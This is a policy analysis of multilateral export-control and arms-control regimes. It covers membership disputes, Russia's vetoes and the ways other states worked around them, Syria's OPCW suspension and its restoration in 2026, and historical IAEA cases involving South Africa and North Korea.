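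In 2008 the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the rule on full inspections. India did not become a member, but members could now sell to it, and by 2010 the United States, Russia and France were preparing to export reactors there. China went along with the exemption while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination". Hibbs writes that for China and Pakistan the American deal with India was "a game changer". The exemption made it awkward for the United States to hold China to a rule that it had just persuaded the group to waive for India, though it does not make China's claim about an old contract more convincing.

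India applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2015 (Biswas 2015) and joined a year later. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, seven years after President Obama backed its entry, and the Australia Group in 2018. Its bid for the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed at a meeting in Seoul in June 2016, where China objected that India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ten years later India was still gathering endorsements, most recently from Slovakia (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India nuclear suppliers group membership*).

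The criteria can partly explain India's case. Wassenaar accepts a state that acts in accordance with the NPT without having joined it, according to NTI. It also made sense to treat India and Pakistan differently, because A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's weapons programme, sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Political alignment also mattered. India has joined all three export-control groups that China does not belong to, but it has not been admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the only one where China has a veto. Other NSG members also opposed India's admission. In 2011, Hibbs reported that more members had doubts about admitting India than had resisted its 2008 exemption from the group's rules.

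Other applications provide better evidence that alignment affects admission. After Bulgaria joined the MTCR in 2004, Russia refused to approve any more applicants from the European Union or NATO, according to Brockmann and colleagues. At least nine more EU states had applied by 2022. EU law already uses the groups' control lists, so it is hard to see which criterion all nine could have failed. Türkiye alone has blocked Cyprus for many years. Meeting the criteria helps an applicant, but a single determined member can still keep it out. A failed criterion matters less if a powerful member sponsors the applicant and nobody objects.

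Joining the MTCR changed India's trade more than its export policy. India had committed to the group's guidelines in 2008, eight years before it joined. Those guidelines treat sales to members and non-members alike, but American law targets foreigners who help a non-member's missile programme, according to The Wire's *What the MTCR Membership Means for India and What It Doesn't*. India's suppliers therefore had less to fear from that law once India was a member. The NSG's refusal to admit India has not persuaded it to sign the NPT. India can already buy reactors under the 2008 exemption, so it mainly lacks a say in the NSG's decisions, including any on Pakistan.

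### Reviewing China's applications

In June 2026 SIPRI suggested that members of the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar review China's pending applications. It was responding to the controls China has placed since 2023 on exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them. These controls go far beyond anything on the groups' lists. SIPRI hopes that small steps towards including China might encourage it to drop the extra controls and, in the long run, bring its system closer to the groups' aims. China has shown some interest in the groups. A government paper at the end of 2025 stressed its active part in the NSG and its contacts with the other three. SIPRI concedes that the idea is "highly challenging" at present and that China might keep using its controls to coerce others whatever the groups do.

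Critics can object that admitting China would give it a permanent veto in return for benefits that members could only hope for. China could keep its mineral controls, because the groups let members control more than the lists require. It has already used a veto in the NSG against India. It has also sponsored UN resolutions criticising "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and the Elcano Royal Institute regards China's proposal for a universal system of export controls as a challenge to the existing groups. More generally, Elcano holds that competing interests often outweigh the advantages of a wider membership.

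The objection to admitting China is strongest for the Australia Group, which Elcano considers more efficient because neither Russia nor China is a member. It is weaker for Wassenaar and the MTCR, where Russia has been vetoing new controls since 2022. If China joined them, though, it could keep blocking controls even if Russia changed its policy.

Members could, however, review China's case without admitting it, and China's history is a reason to keep the two decisions separate. They could use a review to ask for a stronger presumption against missile exports, better enforcement and a complete written list of any contracts that China wants to exempt. They would have to get these before voting to admit China, because once admitted it could veto any new conditions.

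## What can the other members do when one state blocks a forum?

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several major additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and the other 41 members can neither outvote nor expel it. Many of them have responded by controlling the goods Russia kept off the lists under their own laws. Governments have bypassed other vetoes by monitoring North Korea without the United Nations and by writing weapons treaties outside consensus-based forums.

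### Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The goods at issue include quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and machines for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Wassenaar's meetings are confidential, so most accounts of the vetoes come from Russia's opponents and from researchers, but the accounts agree. The European Commission wrote in a memorandum accompanying its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) that the export-control groups had made few changes to their lists in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. SIPRI also reports vetoes in the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

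Russia has an obvious motive for blocking longer control lists, which would help Western governments keep chips and machine tools away from its arms industry. According to CSIS, Russia also values Wassenaar for the international status it confers and as a way to ensure the arrangement is not turned against it.

Russia has reportedly kept out new members too. Montenegro began its application about ten years ago and has since joined NATO. According to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the country meets all the conditions, and Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members "for some time". The Russian embassy did not reply to questions about it. The European Commission has reported that one member, which it did not name, is also blocking Albania. Serbian analyst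 Aleksandar Radić said that Serbia is waiting as well. Serbia has much better relations with Moscow than Montenegro does, so Russia's hostility to NATO may not explain every delay.

Keeping Montenegro out does little to reduce the arrangement's coverage, because Montenegrin law already refers to the Wassenaar lists. Montenegro has no say in changing the lists, however, and does not receive the information that members exchange.

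Wassenaar also has difficulties that Russia did not cause. CSIS found that adding a technology to the list could take up to three years, and members hold only one plenary meeting a year. The United States has also withdrawn some of its support. The Department of Commerce reportedly limited travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and, according to a report that SIPRI cites, "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". SIPRI now describes the United States as "until recently" a leading member of all four groups. If American specialists stay at home, members may never work out a good proposal, let alone reach the stage at which Russia could veto it.

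### Wassenaar minus one

In January 2024 American and EU officials discussed continuing Wassenaar's work without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS describes three versions: expelling Russia, founding a new group, or keeping Wassenaar and adopting matching controls outside it.

Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. Even if the other members found a way around that, CSIS warns that some of them might leave in protest.

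A new group could start with members that already agree. But many countries' export laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, so closing the arrangement would leave those laws referring to lists that nobody maintained. Governments could avoid this by keeping Wassenaar alongside the new group, but they would then have to staff two sets of meetings. European governments also worried that a group founded by the United States and its allies would look like an alliance against China and put their trade at risk. Some Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mainly German engineering companies, preferred that Wassenaar's members carry out the proposals they had already discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them.

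Governments largely did what VDMA suggested. France introduced national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, and Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and others followed within the year. Matching controls that some states adopt outside a blocked forum are called plurilateral controls. Japan described its measures as a supplement to Wassenaar, and none of these governments left the arrangement, so they were not trying to replace it.

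### The American licence exception

On 6 September 2024 the United States linked its own controls to those of its partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) placed new controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items. The bureau, which is the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It works as follows:

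1. The United States adds an item to its control list and requires a licence to export it to any country.
2. Another government adopts an equivalent control on the same item under its own law.
3. The bureau enters that country in a public table as eligible for that item.
4. Companies may then send the item to that country without applying for an American licence. The exception also covers re-exports, which are shipments onward from one foreign country to another.
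5. A company that wants to send the item to a country without an equivalent control still has to apply, and the bureau can refuse.

No stage requires a vote, so Russia cannot use a veto. A government that dislikes a control can decline to adopt it but cannot stop others from adopting it. Governments that join in also benefit from the exception, because their companies can get American technology with less paperwork. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge, called it a "license exception for trusted partners", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

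Eleven countries initially qualified for the exception: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. It covered 24 technologies, but not every country was eligible for each of them, so a country could qualify for quantum computers and still need licences for chipmaking equipment. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that exporters have to check both the country and the item.

The scheme gives the United States more control than it has in Wassenaar, because American officials alone decide whether a foreign control is equivalent and can revise the table. CSIS adds that the United States may go back to applying its own rules to foreign companies' exports if partners don't adopt equivalent controls. A partner's choice was therefore partly between adopting the control voluntarily and having the United States impose similar rules on its firms.

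### The European Union's lists

The EU needed a different method because a single list of dual-use goods applies in all 27 member states. The Commission normally updates it each year to reflect the export-control groups' decisions. When the groups could not decide, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted their own national lists, which may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

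Separate national export control lists work badly in the EU's single market. If one EU country controls exports of a machine and another does not, a company in the first can ship the machine freely to the second and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice president, cited this loophole when he argued for a uniform set of controls.

The legal obstacle was Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation. It lets the Commission amend the EU's control list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the export-control groups, or under international treaties. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission concluded that these commitments counted under Article 17 even though Wassenaar had not added the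 items to its own list. It adopted the update on 8 September.

That is a generous reading of the article. A critic could say that membership in Wassenaar does not turn a promise among EU governments into a Wassenaar commitment, and that Cyprus is not a member. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the governments, objected within the two months it had to do so. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, the day after its publication as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The following July, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission treated such commitments as an ordinary reason for updating the list and asked to keep the power for another five years.

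The Commission used the method again on 14 September 2026. It announced that the new update combined decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with additional commitments by member states, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions include:

- equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips
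- some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies
- machines for additive manufacturing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants.

The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the software company AEB. The update lists the advanced chips and chipmaking tools under the numbers 3A501 and 3B501, which belong to a separate series for EU controls that go beyond those the groups have agreed.

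There was also a motive besides security for acting together. The Netherlands had restricted exports of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML under American pressure. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, writes that the Commission hopes moving decisions to the EU will spare individual countries from facing such pressure alone.

### What Wassenaar's members lost and kept

The most obvious loss is a uniform control list. A company exporting from several countries now has to compare American, British, Japanese and EU controls on what may be the same machine, and each government updates its list on its own schedule. Britain's revised list took effect on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU's, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). National lists also persist within the EU. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the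 Commission published a new collection of them in July 2026. Member states may, but need not, require licences for items on one another's lists.

It is less clear whether controls now arrive more slowly. France acted in February 2024 and the EU-wide list followed 21 months later, so exporters could use the loophole that Dombrovskis described for a long time. But once all the member states had agreed, the list took effect in less than six months. That is slower than one government can act alone, but faster than the three years in Wassenaar.

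The controls also reach fewer countries than a Wassenaar decision would. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 32 have at least some of the new controls. These are 26 EU states and six other countries that revised their controls in 2024 (the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway). The remaining ten include India and South Korea. Non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's and can copy the new ones too, but they would have to choose whose version to follow. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict controls, and nearly 150 with weak oversight.

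Wassenaar is still useful. Its members made small updates to the control lists in 2025 and continued their technical discussions, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of a yearbook chapter. Specialists had debated quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing in Wassenaar before governments wrote controls on them into national and EU law. This helps to explain why the members adopted such similar controls without a common decision.

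It also means the American travel restrictions could do more damage than they first appear to. Matching controls depend on officials from different countries agreeing on exact technical thresholds, such as how powerful a chip must be to need a licence. Officials can negotiate these thresholds in Wassenaar or in smaller meetings, but the restrictions reportedly affected both. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposes working with partners to apply American restrictions to the partners' exports of chipmaking equipment. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect the effort to fail unless the United States resumes serious talks with those partners.

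### Monitoring North Korea outside the United Nations

A group of states can adopt its own export controls without Russia's help. Investigating whether other states obey sanctions is harder, because governments hold much of the evidence and may not want to share it.

From 2009 a panel of eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese, monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. It collected information from governments, investigated suspected violations and reported to the Security Council, usually twice a year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, so the panel closed at the end of April. Thirteen of the council's 15 members had voted for renewal, and China had abstained.

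Russia argued that the panel had become a tool of Western policy and wanted the sanctions themselves to require regular renewal. The United States and its allies replied that Russia was protecting its own arms trade, since the panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The timing supports their explanation, although Russia had also argued for easing the sanctions before the war. The veto ended only the expert monitoring, and all UN members must still carry out the sanctions.

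In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team concluded that North Korea had sent Russia as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and the government's use of IT workers abroad to earn money.

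The new team has some advantages over the panel, since no Russian expert can delay or soften its findings and its members include governments with large intelligence services. But the eleven members are the United States and ten of its allies and close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss the team's reports more easily than those of a panel that included their own nationals. North Korea's foreign minister called the team unlawful. The team also has no UN mandate to request information from other governments, so a port authority in a country that wants to stay out of the dispute has less reason to answer its letters than it had to answer the panel's.

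### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Governments have also moved whole negotiations out of blocked forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members deadlocked over autonomous weapons in November 2026, was the main forum for limiting landmines in the 1990s. Its members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines, which are designed to explode when a person steps on or near them, but not to ban them.

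That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The organisers invited states that accepted this goal to negotiate, and states at the final conference in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew from the negotiations when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

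In 2006, the same consensus forum failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then led a similar process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

Any state can still join either treaty if it accepts the ban as written. This produced strict rules. The parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which they could hardly have promised to do in a text that every military power had to approve. The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties.

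The landmine treaty may have influenced some states outside it, such as the United States, which has exported very few anti-personnel mines since the 1990s. But Congress had stopped exports in 1992, before the treaty existed, and the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine in late 2024. It had begun sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023.

### Access, legitimacy and coverage

| Way round the veto | Access to information | Source of authority | Coverage |
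|---|---|---|---|
| Matching export controls | Each government's own licensing records, plus technical talks in Wassenaar | National and EU law | About 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members, with differing lists |
| North Korea monitoring team | Members' intelligence, and whatever others choose to share | Agreement among eleven states, monitoring sanctions that the UN adopted | Can investigate activity anywhere, but without a right to cooperation |
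| Landmine and cluster munition treaties | Parties' reports on their own stocks | Treaties open to every state | About 160 parties on landmines and 110 on cluster munitions, without the United States, Russia or China |

Russia's absence weakens export controls least, because the participating governments are limiting what their own companies sell. The controls can work to the extent that buyers cannot easily get those goods elsewhere. The absence weakens the monitoring team more, because the team cannot see records held by Russian and Chinese ports, banks and border posts. A heavily armed state's absence weakens a weapons ban most, because that state may keep using the weapons that its neighbours have given up.

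The landmine treaty nevertheless has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the other two arrangements. Its parties come from every region, and many have mines to clear on their own territory. The eleven allied governments represent fewer countries, and the American licence exception depends on one government's decisions. But broad support gave the treaty's parties no power over Russia, and that lack of power eventually weakened the treaty.

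### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Russian forces have laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 five parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, all neighbours of Russia, decided they could no longer do without anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty, in March 2025.

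Each of the five gave the required six months' notice, so the withdrawals were lawful. They also don't fit the definition of undermining well, since the governments wanted to defend their borders and showed no sign of wanting the treaty to fail. Supporters of the treaty feared that the withdrawals would have much the same effect as undermining it, because other states could now argue that the ban applies only in peacetime. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, so the threat from Russia did not make withdrawal inevitable.

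Ukraine told the other parties in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. Several parties objected that Ukraine therefore remains under the ban.

Critics of the Ottawa process can cite these departures as evidence that a ban without the major military powers was bound to weaken once one of them went to war, but the less strict agreement that includes Russia has not done better. Russia is a party to the 1996 rules on landmines, which require forces to record minefields and take precautions to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, has accused Russia of breaking those rules in Ukraine.

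## What happened to states that were suspended, voted out or isolated?

Where members of a body can outvote a state, they can take away some of its rights instead of working around it. They may do this to push the state to comply, or simply to keep it away from decisions. Since 2021, the OPCW's members have suspended Syria and voted Russia off the council. In two older cases, South Africa and North Korea fell out with the IAEA while secretly working on nuclear weapons. South Africa later gave up its weapons, while North Korea went on to test its own.

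### Syria before the suspension

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a poison gas attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical arsenal in a deal that stopped President Obama from taking military action, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*. Within a year, a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations had removed all the chemicals Syria had declared. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

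Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and Syria had amended it 20 times by September 2024 as OPCW specialists kept finding gaps. Britain told the Security Council in December 2023 that nobody could account for hundreds of tons of chemical agents and thousands of munitions.

Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons, though counts of the attacks differ widely. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2019) documented about 222 attacks between December 2012 and May 2019 and attributed 217 to the government. International investigators had attributed nine attacks to the government by the end of 2023, according to Malta's delegate at a meeting summarised in the United Nations' *'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist in Syria's Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*. Nine is a minimum because the OPCW's investigators named a culprit only after colleagues had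 established that an attack took place, and only if they found reasonable grounds for doing so.

The investigators' first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and had dropped chlorine on the town's hospital in the third. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the investigators attributed a fourth attack to Syria, a 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib. Nine days later the annual conference suspended Syria's rights.

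Syria's delegate called the allegations fabricated. Quinn and Masterson also quote Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, who said that Western governments were really pursuing "regime change". Western governments did want Assad gone, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. Syria claimed that terrorist groups had staged the Saraqib attack. The investigators considered this and found no concrete evidence for it, and Syria had not shared the materials behind its claim.

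### What Syria did while suspended

*The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by SNHR's head, Abdulghany, explains that Syria's delegates could still attend meetings and submit documents. But Syria's cooperation with the inspectors got worse at first. OPCW specialists had last held talks in Damascus in February 2021, two months before the suspension. Later that year Syria refused a visa to one of them, and the OPCW would not send the team without that expert. According to the United Nations, the expert was the team's technical lead, and Syria's foreign minister made the expert's exclusion a condition for further talks. Syria agreed to exchange letters in the meantime, but did not supply the declarations and documents the OPCW had asked for. The two sides held no formal round of talks for more than two and a half years.

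Syria was already refusing to cooperate before it was suspended. It had missed the 90-day deadline and would not work with the team that identified perpetrators. The suspension may have made Syria more obstructive, since this break came after it and a government that has just lost its rights has less reason to be helpful. But Syria had not cut off access altogether, as it continued to let inspectors into two sites of its main weapons research centre.

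Syria relented somewhat in 2023. It let specialists make a short visit in April, and a full round of talks, which Britain's delegate called a "limited concession", began on 30 October. A month later, the annual conference voted to urge governments to keep certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria, so Syria may have been trying to prevent the vote. It may also have wanted better relations more generally, since the Arab League had readmitted it in May.

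By September 2024 Syria had handed over more documents, including original production logs from one facility. But samples collected in 2020 and 2023 contained traces that Syria could not explain. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2024) treats these traces as signs of possible undeclared full-scale production at two sites, so the OPCW opened two new issues. Syria (2024) replied that it had just resolved three others, and that the OPCW had opened the new ones while they were still discussing the samples.

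The pressure also caused disagreement within the OPCW. Brazil abstained in the November 2023 vote and warned that such contested decisions were eroding support for an organisation that had once worked by consensus. Russia said only 65 states had backed the measure.

### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Four days later the OPCW (2024) pointed out that Syria's obligations had not changed with its government. Because the suspension also stayed in force, the next 19 months are a useful comparison with the Assad years.

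Syria's new authorities soon began cooperating with the OPCW. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025, after Qatar's ambassador to the Netherlands had put him in touch with the new foreign minister. Teams of specialists followed from March. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), by April 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government declared.

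Access did not solve every problem. In January 2026 the OPCW learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army began an investigation. In March the OPCW withdrew its staff from the country for their safety. Air strikes on suspected sites had also made it harder to preserve and assess what was there. The OPCW's council acknowledged in *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) that the new government had few records of its predecessor's secret programme and little expertise in it.

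This exposed a flaw in the terms of the suspension, which required Syria to complete all three measures set in July 2020 before it regained its rights. A new government could grant visas and open archives within weeks, but it could not declare weapons it had not yet found. Under the original terms, Syria might have stayed suspended for years even if it behaved well.

In October 2025 the council encouraged the annual conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued, and the conference relaxed the terms in November. On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's government had left out. The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the council adopted it by consensus (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, DW). The council also approved arrangements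 that day for checking two storage sites and verifying the destruction of some of the weapons.

The October and November decisions both state that they set no precedent. No state can therefore claim a right to the same treatment, but a government can still cite Syria and ask for it. Members might do better to write two sets of conditions from the start. They could restore some rights when a government provides access and records, which are within its control, and the rest once inspectors have verified that the weapons are gone.

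### Did the suspension change Syria's conduct?

The change of government explains Syria's cooperation much better than the suspension does. The suspension was in force for more than three and a half years under Assad, whose government kept the OPCW's specialists out for most of that time. It remained in force for 19 months under his successors, who invited the specialists in within three months of taking power.

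There is also little reason to think that the suspension ended chemical attacks. The four that investigators had attributed to Syria by April 2021 took place in 2017 and 2018. American intelligence blamed Assad's forces for another in Latakia province in May 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Alleges New Syrian Chlorine Attack*. If Syria stopped using these weapons around then, it did so long before it lost its vote. The government had retaken most of the country, and a ceasefire in the north-west in March 2020 reduced the fighting further.

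The number of open issues is a poor guide to how well a state is cooperating. Syria had 19 when the OPCW's council set its deadline in July 2020, 20 in December 2023 and 19 in September 2024. It still had 19 on 29 June 2026, even though the new government had by then given the OPCW access that Assad's had refused for a decade. The count may also rise when a state becomes more honest, because better access can reveal new problems.

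The suspension may have given Syria's new government an extra incentive to cooperate. The government amended the declaration only three and a half weeks before the council voted, which suggests that the prospect of regaining its rights affected the timing. But it had accepted all the OPCW's mandates in February 2025, eight months before the council raised the possibility of ending the suspension. It also had other reasons to cooperate, since it was seeking better relations with Western governments and wanted to hold Assad's officials responsible for attacks on Syrians.

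Members could also suspend a state for reasons that have little to do with changing its behaviour. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls Syria's suspension largely symbolic, but says it signalled that breaches would not be accepted. This may have made other governments more wary of using chemical weapons, though Syria's record alone can't show whether it did. The suspension did little to hinder inspectors, because Syria remained a party to the convention. The new government therefore inherited Syria's obligations, and the OPCW could start work without negotiating a new agreement.

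### Russia's defeats in the OPCW's elections

Russia has not lost any rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has failed four times to win a seat on the OPCW's council. TASS reported Russia's vote counts for the first three elections, and Ukraine's foreign minister published the count for 2026.

| Election | Votes for Russia | States elected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine |
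| 2024 | 56 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) |
| 2025 | 51 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine |
| 2026 | 46 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) |

In 2023 Russia fell one vote short of the 66 it needed to keep its seat on the council. This was the first time in the organisation's history that it had lost the seat, and its support has fallen at every election since.

Ukraine's main accusation is that Russia uses banned chemicals at the front. An older accusation concerns Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who fell ill on a flight in August 2020. The OPCW tested samples from him and found a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which Soviet scientists had developed. Fifty-eight states condemned the poisoning in April 2021, but Russia kept its council seat in the election that November. It lost the seat in 2023, after invading Ukraine in 2022. This suggests that the war influenced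 more votes than the Navalny case did. President Zelensky called the 2023 result a logical consequence of Russia's aggression against his country. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell which governments voted because of chemical weapons and which because of the war.

Russia has argued that it deserves a seat on merit. According to TASS, its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the conference in 2024 that Russia had almost 37 per cent of the Eastern European sites that the OPCW inspects and had destroyed the world's largest chemical arsenal. The argument has some basis, because chemical industry is one of the convention's criteria for the council, but many governments evidently gave more weight to political and security interests.

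After the 2026 vote, Теляшев reports, Tarabrin also complained that the voting formula had in effect forced Russia and its supporters to vote for Russia's opponents. The published totals add up to 274, which suggests that 137 states each had to name two of the three candidates. In that case, 46 states named Russia and one of its rivals, and 91 named both rivals. The formula made Russia's defeats look heavier but did not cause them. If Russia's supporters had been free to name Russia alone, Poland and Estonia would each still have beaten it by 91 votes to 46. The same calculation for 2024 gives 79 to 56.

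His other complaint, that states with shared military and political interests hold more than a third of the council, is plausible. The convention reserves ten of the 41 seats for Western states and five for Eastern Europe, and all five Eastern European seats are now going to Ukraine or members of NATO. A decision on substance needs 28 votes, so these 15 states could block one, but to pass one they would need 13 more votes from states in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Tarabrin therefore exaggerated when he said that the bloc could alter the convention's provisions to suit itself.

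Russia can still do a good deal without a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It votes in the annual conference and attends council meetings as an observer, and it exercised a right of reply at one in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The head of its delegation, Kirill Lysogorsky, said in 2024 that its exclusion created barriers to open discussion and the exchange of information. That may be partly true of informal bargaining among council members, but Russia can make its case at council meetings.

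Russia's defeats have had no visible effect on the conduct Ukraine complains about. Ukraine was making the same accusation in November 2026 as before the first vote. This is hardly surprising, because a seat on a supervisory council matters little to a government compared with an advantage in a war. The other members gained a council on which a state accused of using chemical weapons no longer votes on how to respond. They could value that even if they never expected it to change Russia's behaviour.

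### South Africa at the IAEA

South Africa was a founding member of the IAEA and held the board seat reserved for the most advanced nuclear state in Africa. In June 1977 the board gave that seat to Egypt. In 1979 the IAEA's General Conference in New Delhi rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates. Many governments objected above all to apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, but they also suspected that the country was preparing to make a nuclear bomb.

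Those who suspected South Africa of seeking a nuclear bomb were right. It built six nuclear weapons before President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered the programme closed. Technicians dismantled the weapons, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, and IAEA inspectors used production records to check that the country had accounted for its nuclear material.

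Supporters of exclusion could argue that isolation took 14 years to work. De Klerk gave this view some support when he told parliament that the weapons had become an obstacle to South Africa's foreign relations. But losing a board seat was a very small part of that isolation, which included a UN arms embargo from 1977 and heavy trade and financial sanctions in the 1980s. These measures also did not stop South Africa from building the weapons, and the arms embargo may have strengthened the case for them among officials who felt their country stood alone.

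A second explanation is that the threat went away. South African troops had been fighting in Angola against forces that included tens of thousands of Cubans with Soviet support. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. De Klerk gave this as a reason too. A third explanation is that his government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. De Klerk's motives may have included all three. The security explanation accounts best for the date, since South Africa had been isolated for years before 1989 without giving up its nuclear weapons.

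### North Korea's departure

North Korea left the IAEA and the NPT of its own accord rather than being expelled. It had joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of how much plutonium it had produced did not match their samples. In February 1993 they asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

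On 10 June 1994 the IAEA's board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea because it was removing fuel from a reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. North Korea quit the agency on 13 June. A government willing to destroy that evidence was probably not going to give inspectors the full history of its programme to keep some technical aid, even if the penalty provoked its exit, as the timing suggests.

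In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, although North Korea was no longer a member of the agency. It remained a party to the NPT throughout. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

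Some people blame North Korea's cheating for the collapse and others blame American hostility, including President Bush's description of the country as part of an "axis of evil". On either account, North Korea left the NPT because of its dispute with the United States and its wish for a deterrent. Losing IAEA technical assistance eight years earlier probably played little part. But the case shows the risk of pressing a state that can leave. After leaving the treaty, North Korea claimed it was no longer bound not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors lost access to its reactors.

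### Statistical studies of suspension

In Syria, South Africa and Yugoslavia, cooperation followed a change of leader. Yugoslavia returned to the OSCE in November 2000, a month after Slobodan Milošević lost power. Isolation could conceivably have helped to bring in new leaders in South Africa, where sanctions hurt the economy for years, but not in Syria, where Assad fell to a rebel offensive unrelated to the country's loss of voting rights in The Hague.

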